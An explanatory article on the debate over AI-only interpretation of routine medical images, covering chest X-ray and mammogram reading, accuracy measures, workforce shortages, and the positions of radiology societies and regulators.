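# Should radiologists stop reading routine medical images? The arguments over AI-only interpretation

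## What routine reading involves and what it means to leave it to AI

Radiology is the medical specialty that uses images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI scans, to diagnose disease and follow its course. A radiologist is a doctor who interprets these images and reports on them to the clinician who requested them. Much of the work consists of routine studies, which are examinations that hospitals carry out in large numbers, such as the plain chest X-ray and the screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast for women without symptoms. Most screening studies show nothing wrong.

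Over the past decade, developers have built AI systems that detect abnormalities on such images, and some now match or outdo radiologists at particular tasks. In assisted reading, which is still the usual practice, a radiologist reads the study with the AI's output in view and signs the report. In AI-only reading, also known as autonomous interpretation or autonomous reporting, the AI issues the result and no radiologist looks at the study. *Automation, not replacement* (Keen, 2026) reports that the Berlin company Vara holds a European certificate for reporting clearly normal mammograms in this way, and that ChestLink, a product for normal chest X-rays, also carries the European mark. How far hospitals and screening programmes should adopt AI-only reading is now a practical dispute, and the answer depends partly on what a radiologist does with an ordinary film.

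### A chest X-ray from referral to report

The sample patient in *How to Read Your Chest X-ray Report*, a guide on RadiologyInfo.org, is a 64-year-old man with a history of lung cancer and a new, persistent cough. His doctor requests a chest X-ray and includes this history on the request. The Royal College of Radiologists' *The diagnostic radiology life cycle* (2025) describes the steps that follow in Britain. Someone in the radiology department checks that an X-ray can answer the doctor's question and that the likely benefit justifies the radiation, a judgement that UK law reserves for humans. The department then books the man in. A radiographer, who operates the equipment, confirms his identity, takes the X-ray, checks that the image is good enough and sends it to the hospital's image archive, where it joins the worklist of studies awaiting a report.

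The radiologist then opens the image alongside the patient's history and any earlier films. The first step is detection, which covers more than the lungs. The guide's sample report also includes tubes and lines, the heart, the space between the lungs, and the bones. In its *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025), the Royal College of Radiologists calls for a review of the whole image, including areas nobody asked about.

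The radiologist next compares the image with the chest X-ray the man had three years earlier. One of the guide's sample conclusions begins "New nodule in the left lung", and the radiologist needs the older film to know that the nodule is new. A nodule unchanged since 2020 would be much less worrying. The patient's history matters too, since a small shadow means something different in a man who has had lung cancer than in a young patient with a fever.

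The radiologist finishes with advice. The sample report recommends a CT scan for the nodule and, for a patient with pneumonia, another X-ray in four to six weeks to make sure the infection has cleared. The College wants the conclusion to answer the referrer's question directly, explain any uncertainty and make specific recommendations, and it discourages stock phrases such as "clinical correlation advised". The radiologist then signs the report, and it goes back to the doctor.

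On a normal film, most of this takes only a line or two. The radiologist does not have to work out how long a nodule has been there and usually has no next step to choose, which helps explain why proposals for AI-only reading tend to start with normal studies.

### A screening mammogram from invitation to result

The English breast screening programme invites women for a mammogram every three years from the age of 50 up to 71, without waiting for symptoms, solely to look for signs of cancer. A British occupational standard, Skills for Health's *Review mammography images for the presence of abnormalities* (2019), lists the reader's tasks. The reader matches the images to the paperwork, reads what staff recorded at the appointment and judges the technical quality. She examines the whole area of every image, compares it with previous mammograms for any significant change, and works out the nature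 of anything that looks abnormal. Then she decides whether to recall the woman and, if so, makes sure the right further tests follow.

European programmes usually practise double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently. In England, some readers are specially trained radiographers, according to PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016). Arbitration settles disagreements between readers. Most women then receive a normal result, and the programme recalls the others for assessment. According to the government's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment*, this either confirms a cancer or high-risk lesion, or returns the woman to ordinary screening.

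Few women who attend breast screening have cancer. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports 19,291 cancers among 2.15 million women screened in 2024/25, or 9.0 per 1,000. The reader of a mammogram looks for one disease and makes a nearly yes-or-no decision. That makes the task easier to specify for a machine than reading a chest X-ray, where the reader has to check for problems such as a broken rib or a misplaced tube as well as a tumour.

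### Degrees of AI involvement

AI can enter this sequence at several points. The oldest tools mark regions for the radiologist to judge. Vara, which sells a competing kind of product, dates these tools to the early 2000s and criticizes them for marking too many harmless findings. Most current breast systems also rate how suspicious a finding is. Other software reorders the worklist so that radiologists read films with suspected emergencies sooner. A radiologist still reads every study with all of these tools, but a patient may wait longer if the worklist software misses their abnormality.

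In a programme with double reading, AI can also replace one of the two readers. This removes a lot of human work, but one person still looks at each woman's images, so it is not AI-only reading.

When the AI clears a study, it reports the study as normal and no one else reads it. Under this arrangement, the AI sorts the day's images, issues the normal results itself and passes everything else to radiologists, who read those studies in the usual way. An AI that read everything would also report the abnormal studies, including the one where the report describes the nodule and advises a CT scan. Neither Vara's certificate nor ChestLink's role extends that far.

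Several researchers have arranged such uses on a scale, including Ghuwalewala, Kulkarni and colleagues in *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (2022). The version in *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* runs from level 0, with no AI, to level 4, where no radiologist validates the result. At level 2, the AI separates normal from abnormal studies, but a radiologist still validates its work. At level 3, the AI acts autonomously and a radiologist approves only complex cases. For a patient with a normal-looking film, the biggest change comes between levels 2 and 3, because a radiologist no longer checks the film.

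### How to measure a reader's accuracy

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer. The prevalence, the share of people who have the disease, is then 1%, close to the English figure. The AI gives each mammogram a score, and the programme chooses an operating point, the score below which the AI calls a study normal. The counts here are invented:

| | Cautious operating point | Bolder operating point |
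|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 99 | 95 |
| Cancers cleared by mistake | 1 | 5 |
| Normal studies flagged | 4,950 | 2,970 |
| Normal studies cleared | 4,950 | 6,930 |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 95% |
| Specificity | 50% | 70% |
| Miss rate among cleared studies | 1 in 4,951 | 1 in 1,387 |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal studies that a reader calls abnormal, and specificity is the share of normal studies that the reader calls normal. At the cautious setting, the AI correctly identifies 99 of 100 abnormal studies and 4,950 of 9,900 normal ones. Both columns describe the same AI at different settings. At the bolder setting, it spares radiologists another 1,984 studies but misses four more cancers.

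The miss rate among cleared studies (the share that contain a relevant abnormality) also depends on who is examined. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) cites reports of abnormalities in 1% to 20% of preventive chest X-rays. With the bolder setting's sensitivity and specificity but a prevalence of 20%, the AI would clear 5,700 of 10,000 studies, and 100 of those, or 1 in 57, would be abnormal.

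Low prevalence can therefore make a poor reader look good. A program that labeled every mammogram in the example "normal" would be right 99% of the time and find no cancer, so a low miss rate means little unless the sensitivity is also reported. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* (2026) explains that testing for a rare disease also produces many false alarms, because so many of the people tested are healthy. At the bolder setting, only 95 of the 3,065 flagged women, about 3%, have cancer.

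Radiologists also miss disease. The same article gives their average error rate on diagnostic images as 3% to 5%. A fair evaluation would compare what AI catches on its own with what radiologists would have caught on the same studies, which is harder to find out than either error rate alone.

### Hinton's prediction and what happened to radiologists

The idea that machines would take over this work became famous in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's forecast that AI would perform the diagnostic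 task, which lay within Hinton's expertise, from his career advice, which depended on hospitals, regulators and insurers as well as software.

The advice looks wrong in hindsight. Between 2014 and 2023, the number of US radiologists enrolled in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, rose by 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). Growth relative to population was slight, from 11.1 per 100,000 people in 2010 to 11.5 in 2022, according to a Yale analysis reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* (2026). Britain added the equivalent of 808 full-time radiologists in five years, but the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* still puts the shortfall of consultants at 32%, because the number of complex scans grew faster than the workforce.

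Part of the explanation is that radiologists do more than read images. British consultants spend 48% of their time on reporting, and much of the rest on meetings about patients, teaching and advice to other doctors. The tools were also narrow. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), Mousa describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models, Mousa writes, look for a single finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Nearly three-quarters of British departments that use AI to help interpret images report no effect on their workload.

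The profession's good health is weak evidence that radiologists will keep doing routine reading, although Gans takes it as grounds for confidence that AI will not displace people. The number of radiologists grew while hospitals used AI almost entirely alongside them and while, in the US, Medicare paid for a study only if a physician made the final reading. That growth is evidence that demand for radiologists survived assisted reading, but it doesn't settle whether a chest X-ray that an AI has correctly called normal also needs a radiologist. Hinton has since conceded that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he told the *New York Times* in 2025 that his 2016 remark concerned image analysis alone, as AuntMinnie reported in *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

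### The precedent in eye screening

AI-only diagnosis arrived within Hinton's five years, but in eye care. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes. The software checks the quality of the pictures, searches them for typical lesions such as small haemorrhages and combines its findings into a single output. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* lists the two possible results: see an eye specialist, or come back for another screening in 12 months.

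The evidence came from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), by a group with ties to the system's maker. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the AI's results with an expert reading centre's verdict on better and wider photographs. The AI caught 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease and correctly passed 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, both above the targets set in advance. The AI referred all 16 patients with the most advanced form of retinopathy. However, 25 of the 581 people it passed, about 1 in 23, had disease that warranted referral, in a sample the investigators had enriched with higher-risk patients.

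An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop in sensitivity largely to the stricter comparison and to the use of photographs taken by clinic staff with four hours' training. Readers can question any claim that an AI "matches specialists" in the same way, by asking who took the images and how the investigators established the correct diagnoses.

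IDx-DR has since spread to more than 1,000 clinics, by its manufacturer's count, and a second system, EyeArt, gained FDA clearance in 2020, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026). These systems are only a partial precedent for radiology. Fewer than half of people with diabetes kept to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, so for many patients the alternative to the AI was no examination. Women who attend breast screening already have their images read by a person, often two, and AI-only reading would remove those readers.

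### Three positions

Some would take radiologists off routine studies once AI reads them better than radiologists do. The chief executive of NYC Health + Hospitals, the biggest public hospital system in the US, for example, said it "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI" if the rules permitted, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). Others would keep a physician on every study. The Royal College of Radiologists comes close to this by requiring a named human author to review, verify and approve anything AI contributes to a report. AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* describes a proposal by the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol to divide the studies, leaving some entirely to AI, some to a radiologist and the rest to a combination of the two.

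## The case for taking radiologists off routine studies

Mitchell Katz, a specialist in internal medicine, has run the 11-hospital NYC Health + Hospitals system since 2018. On 25 March 2026, at a Crain's New York Business forum, he told other hospital chiefs that AI could take over from many radiologists "at this moment, if we are ready to do the regulatory challenge". AI would read the images first, and radiologists would look only at those it flagged as abnormal, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace radiologists with AI*. Katz asked the other chiefs whether they had any reason not to press New York State to let AI read images "without a radiologist".

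Katz wants this partly because rising demand for imaging has made radiologists more expensive, and partly because he thinks AI could bring breast screening to more women. David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said the AI his hospitals use on mammograms is "actually better than human beings". When it gives a negative result for a woman who is not at high risk, he said, it is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. At the English cancer rate, a program that called every mammogram negative would be wrong 90 times in 10,000, so 3 would be a very good result. But a hospital can count only the misses it learns about, and a missed cancer may not be found until the next mammogram or until the woman notices a lump.

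Sandra Scott, the head of One Brooklyn Health, said that replacing radiologists with AI "would be a game-changer" for a safety-net institution like hers, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. But Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately lead to harm and deaths. Doctors Council (2026), which represents physicians in Katz's hospitals, asked the leadership to "value healers over algorithms".

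Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department and once reported to Katz's deputy there, gave a more specific reply on 12 April at the meeting of the American Roentgen Ray Society (ARRS). According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, the health department has an annual budget of $9.2 billion and expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Its income is largely fixed, so AI could help only by cutting costs. Radiology labour accounts for less than 1% of the budget, or under $92 million. Even if AI replaced every radiologist at no cost, the savings would cover less than 8% of the expected deficit.

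That is a good answer to anyone who hopes AI will fix a hospital's finances, but it doesn't help a patient waiting for a report, so the case for AI-only reading looks stronger when it rests on the shortage of radiologists than on their salaries. Brunner also said that the technology isn't ready, citing hallucinations and missing infrastructure, and he expects lawyers, legislators and lobbyists to fight any change in the rules. Hallucination is mainly a problem with programs that write text. The errors made by software that only sorts mammograms into normal and abnormal are simpler misclassifications.

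### The shortage of radiologists

The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that Britain has 32% fewer consultant radiologists (senior specialists) than it needs, a shortfall of 2,313 full-time consultants. It expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2030. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, grew by 5.9% a year, while the consultant workforce grew by 3.9%. About a fifth of today's consultants will probably retire by 2030.

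The delays are harder to dismiss than the College's shortfall figure, which a sceptical minister might discount because the College represents radiologists and measures the shortfall against a staffing level it considers safe. England aims to have every study reported within four weeks, but more than a million missed that target in 2024/25. Almost four in five heads of British radiology departments know of patients whose condition worsened because of delays caused by staff shortages.

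Other countries have milder versions of the problem. Keen reports that about 19% of European radiologists will retire within five years, and that turnover among American radiologists rose from 5.3% in 2013 to 8.5% in 2022. Turnover includes people who move to another employer, so the American rise is better evidence of strain in departments than of a loss of radiologists. By the College's figures, Britain has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, Italy has 23.3 and Sweden has 27, so the argument from scarcity is weaker in Sweden than in Britain, at least on these averages.

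### A late report or none

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), a group of British clinicians, describe what patients might gain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. AI doesn't tire, works through the night and often processes a film within minutes. Patients with normal films would no longer have to wait for results, and radiologists would get sooner to films that show a possible cancer. A clinician who doubted the result could still ask a radiologist to read the film. The group wants proof that the AI is no worse than the College's standard for human reporting. It also wants the law changed, because Britain requires a human to sign every report.

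Some patients wait five weeks for a radiologist's report, but critics of AI-only reading tend to compare the AI with a radiologist who reads the film promptly. One head of department said in the College's census that late reports from the routine backlog were "showing progression of malignancy" and new cancers. If the AI would have flagged those films on the day they were taken, its occasional misses have to be weighed against the harm from the wait.

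According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Radiology delays worst on record despite spend on private providers soaring* (2025), 976,000 scans in England took more than a month to report in 2024, about 2% of the total. CT and MRI made up 434,000 of them. The other 542,000 were simpler studies such as plain films. They were roughly 1.5% of all simpler studies that year, so for more than 98% the alternative to AI was a report within a month. Even that can be slow, since three weeks is a long time for someone with a tumour. Still, the comparison with a late report supports AI-only reading most strongly for the films that would otherwise be late, which are a small share of routine studies.

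A less drastic remedy is to have worklist software move films that look normal to the back of the queue instead of clearing them. But someone still has to read every film. If the department has too few hours for the work, the backlog grows, and it includes films from patients whose disease the AI missed.

Tuberculosis screening is the clearest case where nobody is available to read the films. Many countries with a lot of tuberculosis have very few radiologists, and a screening team with a mobile X-ray machine can take more films than anyone nearby can read. In its 2021 guidelines, the World Health Organization recommended software as an alternative to human readers for interpreting digital chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over for the disease. People whose films the software scores above the programme's threshold have a laboratory test for the bacteria, usually on a sputum sample,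 and the others need no further test.

The WHO made this a conditional recommendation and rated the evidence as low certainty, but it still accepted software as the only reader five years before Katz spoke. Where the WHO's recommendation applies, a laboratory test corrects the software's false alarms without a radiologist, and many of the people the software clears would otherwise have had no reading at all. In Katz's New York hospitals, by contrast, an AI that cleared a mammogram would replace a radiologist who would have read it.

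### Why assisted reading saves so little time

The usual alternative, assisted reading, has not freed much time. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) cites the College's 2024 census, in which 56% of departments said AI had not affected their workload and 37% said it had increased it. In the 2025 census, among departments that used AI to help interpret images, 15% reported more work and 13% reported less. The 2025 figures cover only one kind of tool, so the drop from 37% to 15% is poor evidence that AI's effect on workload is improving.

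Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check everything it marks and work out which marks are false. A British radiologist told the Royal College of Radiologists much the same about software for stroke scans. The radiologist has to check the AI's output, often concludes that it is wrong, and then has to explain the disagreement in the report.

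Even if the AI made no false marks, a radiologist who signs the report would still be responsible for the whole image, so she would have to examine all of it whether or not the AI found anything. On a normal chest X-ray, examining the image is most of the work. The AI can shorten it only if she trusts the software enough to look less carefully, which makes her review a weaker check. Supporters of AI-only reading conclude that a hospital saves significant time only on studies that no radiologist opens. Semafor also suggests that human input may hinder a good AI, as it has in chess.

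These surveys record department heads' impressions, not measured reading times. Some departments had only just installed their software, and slower reading may be worthwhile if it finds cancers earlier. The College instead concludes from the same answers that the health service should put more money into AI for administrative work. Only 11% of departments use AI to draft reports, but 24% of those say it has reduced their workload, the best result for any use in the census. The College calls AI that works alone "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", but accepts that this could change.

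### Where the hours go

Even if clearing a study saves all the time that a radiologist would have spent on it, a normal chest X-ray doesn't take long. Nash and colleagues put chest X-rays at around 40% of all diagnostic imaging, while complex scans make up 28% of British studies, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. The College says that a complex CT scan may take far longer to report than a plain film. The table assumes that a complex scan takes ten times as long as anything else:

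| | Studies out of 100 | Relative time per study (assumed) | Share of reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex scans | 28 | 10 | 80% |
| Chest X-rays | 40 | 1 | 11% |
| Everything else | 32 | 1 | 9% |

If the AI cleared half of the chest X-rays, it would save just under 6% of reading time. British consultants spend about half their time reporting, so each would gain a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Across the country, that equals the work of about 120 full-time radiologists. The College says the country is short of 2,313. If a complex scan takes only five times as long to read as a plain film, the saving rises to the work of about 200 radiologists.

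Both estimates are probably too high. Radiographers already report many of Britain's plain films, so part of the time saved would be theirs. Assuming that AI could clear half is also optimistic. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which AI was over 99% sensitive on chest X-rays, but its specificity at that setting was between 28% and 67%. At 28%, radiologists would still have to read nearly three-quarters of the normal films.

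The 6% saving in reading time would also come only once. The number of complex scans is growing about two percentage points a year faster than the number of consultants, so the saving would be used up in roughly three years.

The backlog used to suit this kind of AI better. AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR: Long waiting times highlight chronic shortage of radiologists* describes a 2014 survey in which about 50 radiology departments in England had 81,137 X-rays, but only 1,697 CT and MRI scans, that had waited more than 30 days for a report. By 2024, CT and MRI accounted for 44% of late reports. The 2014 figures are from a single count and the 2024 figure covers a whole year, but the shift is too large for that difference to explain. AI that clears chest X-rays could still shorten the wait for a great many patients. It would do much less to relieve the shortage of radiologists' hours, because most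 of those hours now go on scans that neither ChestLink nor Vara's software reads.

Breast screening is more promising, because in a programme with double reading, each mammogram the AI clears saves two readings. England's 2.15 million screenings a year take about 4.3 million readings. An AI that cleared half of the women would save a small group of specialised readers more than two million readings a year.

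### Whether more imaging would fill the freed time

More imaging may fill the time that AI frees. If reports come back within minutes, doctors have less reason to hesitate before ordering an X-ray, and a radiologist with a spare hour can read another CT scan. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, the number of CT scans from emergency departments in England doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, while attendances per head stayed level. The College worries that doctors are ordering scans when they should examine the patient or ask a senior colleague.

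In the 2025 census, among departments that use AI in the scanner to help take images, more reported a rise in workload than a fall. The College suggests that faster scanners may produce more scans for radiologists to report. Semafor similarly argues that the number of American radiologists grew after Hinton's forecast because working with AI made them more effective, which increased demand for them. Semafor's explanation is hard to reconcile with the British surveys, in which most departments say AI has made no difference to their workload.

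How much this weakens Katz's case depends on what he wants from the freed time. Extra imaging reduces the savings from a smaller payroll, but it is what he would want if his goal is for more women to have mammograms. The concern is unhelpful scans, which expose patients to radiation and can delay the right diagnosis. The College believes there are already too many of these.

With AI-only reading, unlike assisted reading, an extra chest X-ray that the AI clears takes none of a radiologist's time, so the number of plain films could grow a good deal before it used up the time the AI had saved. Radiologists would still read the films that the AI flags, and some of those lead to CT scans, which take longer to read. The problem hardly arises in breast screening, because England invites women at fixed ages and intervals, and quicker reading would not by itself produce more mammograms.

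### Training more radiologists instead

The obvious alternative is to train more radiologists, and Britain has plenty of applicants. In 2025, 11 people applied for each first-year radiology training post, up from about 4 in 2013. According to modelling commissioned by the Royal College of Radiologists, 10% more training places would halve the shortfall after ten years. AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years* reports that this would also save £100 million over the decade, compared with continuing to rely on outside companies to read scans.

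The obstacle to training and hiring more radiologists is mainly money. English hospitals have to pay half the annual cost of each training post and sometimes turn posts down. About 38% of British departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025, twice the share of the year before. One radiologist who completed the College's qualification in March 2025 reported in the census that finding a job took until December because hospitals had cancelled several positions for lack of funds. The health service is short of money as well as radiologists, and it could shrink the backlog a little by hiring qualified radiologists who are waiting for work.

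Supporters of AI-only reading can fairly argue that new trainees would qualify too late to prevent the expected shortfall. Training takes 5.8 years on average, so a doctor who began in 2026 will finish in about 2032, after the date by which the College expects the shortfall to reach 40%. Trainees also need teaching from consultants who are already behind with their reports, and 83% of department heads worry that the shortage is harming training. In its modelling, the College also assumes that productivity will rise by 1.9% a year, or about 21% over ten years. Assisted reading has not yet produced such gains in British departments. On the estimate above, AI that cleared normal films could supply the first few years of those gains, and the rest would have to come from faster work on CT and MRI.

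## The case for keeping a physician on every study

Radiologists' societies mostly want a physician to look at every study, and they took that view well before Katz spoke in New York. In February 2020, the FDA held a workshop on AI in medical imaging, where several researchers and developers suggested how the agency might authorise software that reads images on its own. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional body for American radiologists, and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which has members in about 150 countries, responded with a joint letter.

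Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that Howard Fleishon of the ACR and Bruce Haffty of the RSNA, who signed the appeal, were thinking of software that identifies normal examinations or rules out critical diseases. They wrote that hospitals use many kinds of scanner and many settings, and that nobody had a dependable way to make sure an algorithm kept performing well over time. Published research also suggested that AI often did poorly on varied groups of patients. They argued that before anyone removed physicians, the public needed assurance that AI would be as safe and effective as physicians, including at using context and noticing secondary findings. They thought this was "a long way off". Their test was fair because it compared AI with radiologists and not with perfection.

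They asked the FDA not to create a route to approval until supervised AI was more widely used and its safety was better documented. They doubted that the agency could give "reasonable assurance" of safety without more testing and surveillance, according to RAPS (2020), a regulatory news service. Supervised AI has since spread, and by October 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, many of them for radiology. Documenting its safety is harder. The American College of Radiology (2026) told the FDA that a radiologist who disagrees with the software rarely stops work to file a complaint. She puts her own conclusion in the report instead, so years of supervised use can pass without anyone counting the mistakes that the AI would have made alone.

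Fleishon and Haffty welcomed one kind of AI that acts without a radiologist. A patient who has a scan after an accident may also have emphysema or thinning bones, and even when the radiologist mentions this, it often goes unnoticed in the report. AI could measure such conditions and send the results straight to the patient's care team. The two chairmen therefore didn't object in principle to AI acting alone. But this use adds a finding to a scan that a radiologist still reads, whereas no radiologist would read a film that AI had cleared as normal.

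### Australia and New Zealand

In January 2024, radiology societies from the United States, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand published a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). They wanted strict performance standards for autonomous AI, continuous testing, staff trained to recognise its failures and a simple way to switch it off, but they did not reject its use.

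John Slavotinek, who co-wrote the statement, was also president of the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR) when it took a firmer line that August. The college's *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024) calls for a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in the decision. RANZCR (2024) explained to members that even a small mistake can have serious consequences when the question is whether a patient has cancer, and that people need to be able to understand an AI's output, both at the time and later. It concluded that humans must stay involved "no matter how advanced the AI".

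No trial could change this position if it is taken literally. A radiologist's small mistake can also have serious consequences, so the danger of errors is a reason to prefer whichever reader makes fewer. To insist on a human reader, the college must also believe that people catch errors that would otherwise go undetected.

In AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*, Slavotinek says that AI could free up specialists' time and end backlogs, and he asks members to supervise it closely. So far, supervised AI has freed up little time in British departments.

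### The qualified end-user

The American College of Radiology's position depends on the term "qualified end-user". Its *Model Legislative Language* (October 2024), a draft for lawmakers to adopt, defines this as a licensed physician who can interpret the images without the AI, has training in using it and can assess whether its output is valid. The definition includes radiologists trained on the software but excludes radiographers, as well as family doctors who rely on radiologists to read X-rays.

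The definition alone does not prohibit anything, but the draft also allows only qualified end-users to use the AI and requires one of them to review and validate its relevant output before anyone makes a decision about the patient's care. If the software classifies a mammogram as normal, telling the woman that she needs no further tests is a decision about her care. A qualified physician must therefore validate the result first, which requires looking at the mammogram, so the hospital is using AI-assisted reading rather than AI-only interpretation.

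The draft leaves the procedure for validation to each hospital's written policy. But it calls for a review of "all relevant" output for accuracy, so a hospital that wanted AI-only reading would have trouble defending a policy that let a radiologist check a sample of the results and approve the rest as a batch.

The ACR also wrote a version for all of medicine, under which only people who can do a task without AI may use AI for it. This would cause trouble for IDx-DR, the eye-screening system that ordinary doctors' offices use. Few of the doctors there could diagnose diabetic retinopathy from photographs themselves, so few would be qualified end-users, and patients would again need a specialist. Places with nobody qualified to do a task could not use AI for it.

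In an October letter to the White House, the American College of Radiology (ACR, 2025) said that the same idea should extend to "hypothetical autonomous AI systems", which hospitals should deploy only under the oversight of qualified end-users. The ACR was writing about American rules, but products of this kind are already more than hypothetical in Europe, where they have certificates. Oversight is a looser requirement than validation. A radiologist could oversee an AI by choosing its operating point and auditing its results, much as the head of a laboratory answers for blood counts that a machine produces. If oversight means this, AI-only interpretation would be possible under the October letter but not under the draft law.

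### The petition to loosen device review

A few months later, the ACR had to apply its principle to a real proposal. Makers of most radiology AI must notify the FDA before they sell a product and show that it is comparable to one already on the market, a process called 510(k). In October 2025, the manufacturer Harrison.ai petitioned the agency to let companies with one such clearance skip the process for later products that detect, diagnose or prioritise abnormalities. Companies would have had to monitor the products after sale and supply them only to sites that trained their users and identified which of them could read the images unaided.

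The ACR didn't oppose the petition outright, but it listed ten recommendations in case the FDA granted it. The first was to keep or strengthen the requirement for a qualified end-user. The ACR wrote that the AI's role was "augmenting—rather than substituting for—expert clinical judgment".

The FDA's rules for some of these products call for evidence that radiologists read better with the software than without it. The ACR also suggested that if only qualified physicians used the products, the agency could judge the software on its own accuracy instead. This is hard to reconcile with the case for a physician on every study, which is that the physician and the AI are safer together. The ACR would be giving up the research that tests how well they work together.

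RSNA (2026) urged the FDA to refuse. A company that has built good software for mammograms has not shown that it can do the same for lung nodules. When radiology AI fails, the failure "may be silent", appearing only as a missed finding or a late diagnosis. Both societies opposed a similar exemption in 2021, according to the American College of Radiology's *Radiology Societies Urge HHS to Reject Proposed Deregulation of Specific AI Software* (2021).

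The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. In a letter quoted in Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency wrote that one clearance does not prove that a manufacturer is proficient even in the methods behind the cleared product. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the agency was also concerned about variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. The decision did not settle anything about AI-only reading, because radiologists would still have read every study had the petition been granted. But the RSNA's point about silent failures matters more when no radiologist sees the images.

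### From guidance to accreditation

In May 2026, the council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved a practice parameter, or formal guideline, for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The ACR (2026) described it as the first of its kind. The text put to the council, the ACR's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, recommends that only qualified end-users who can judge the accuracy of an AI's output should use it. It also advises practices not to communicate or permanently store that output unless a qualified end-user has made it part of the usual reporting process. A hospital that let software send a "normal" result straight to a patient's doctor would be going against this advice.

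The ACR describes its practice parameters as educational, says they do not set a legal standard of care, and accepts that a physician may have good reasons to depart from them. It also plans to revise this parameter as AI improves.

Accreditation could give the advice more force. On 1 December 2026, the ACR launched a programme to accredit radiology facilities that use AI (Imaging Technology News, *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, 2026). It will assess how they govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, 2026). The ACR had told the US health department in February that the practice parameter would be the basis for such a programme (American College of Radiology, 2026). American mammography facilities already need accreditation to operate. If insurers or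 the government expected the same for AI, hospitals might have to put a qualified end-user on every study even if no legislature passed the ACR's draft law.

### Britain, Europe and Canada

The Royal College of Radiologists leaves more room for AI-only reading. In January 2026 it did not consider autonomous AI ready, but it said that such AI "could, in time, play a greater role" in diagnosis and noted that large British trials were under way. It wants the evidence required to rise with the AI's autonomy and possible effect on patients. Software that clears chest X-rays would need stronger evidence than software that marks a nodule for a radiologist to consider, but it could eventually have enough. The Royal College doesn't say how much would be enough, so a cautious regulator could follow its principle and still refuse to allow AI-only reading. The Royal College has also asked for a national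 discussion of liability that would cover fully autonomous tools.

The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for today's departments is more conservative. Under its draft *Integrating image analysis AI with radiology reporting workflows*, radiologists continue to issue the report even after a department has adopted AI.

European radiologists have concentrated on the European Union's AI Act. *Guiding AI in radiology*, from the European Society of Radiology (ESR), lists human oversight as one of nine priorities, to protect clinical decisions and prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. The society has also asked EU officials to explain what the Act means by "varying levels of autonomy". *ESR answers to the consultation on AI Act prohibitions* points out that the phrase covers both fracture detectors and far more independent systems. The answer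 matters because AI-only products are already on sale in Europe.

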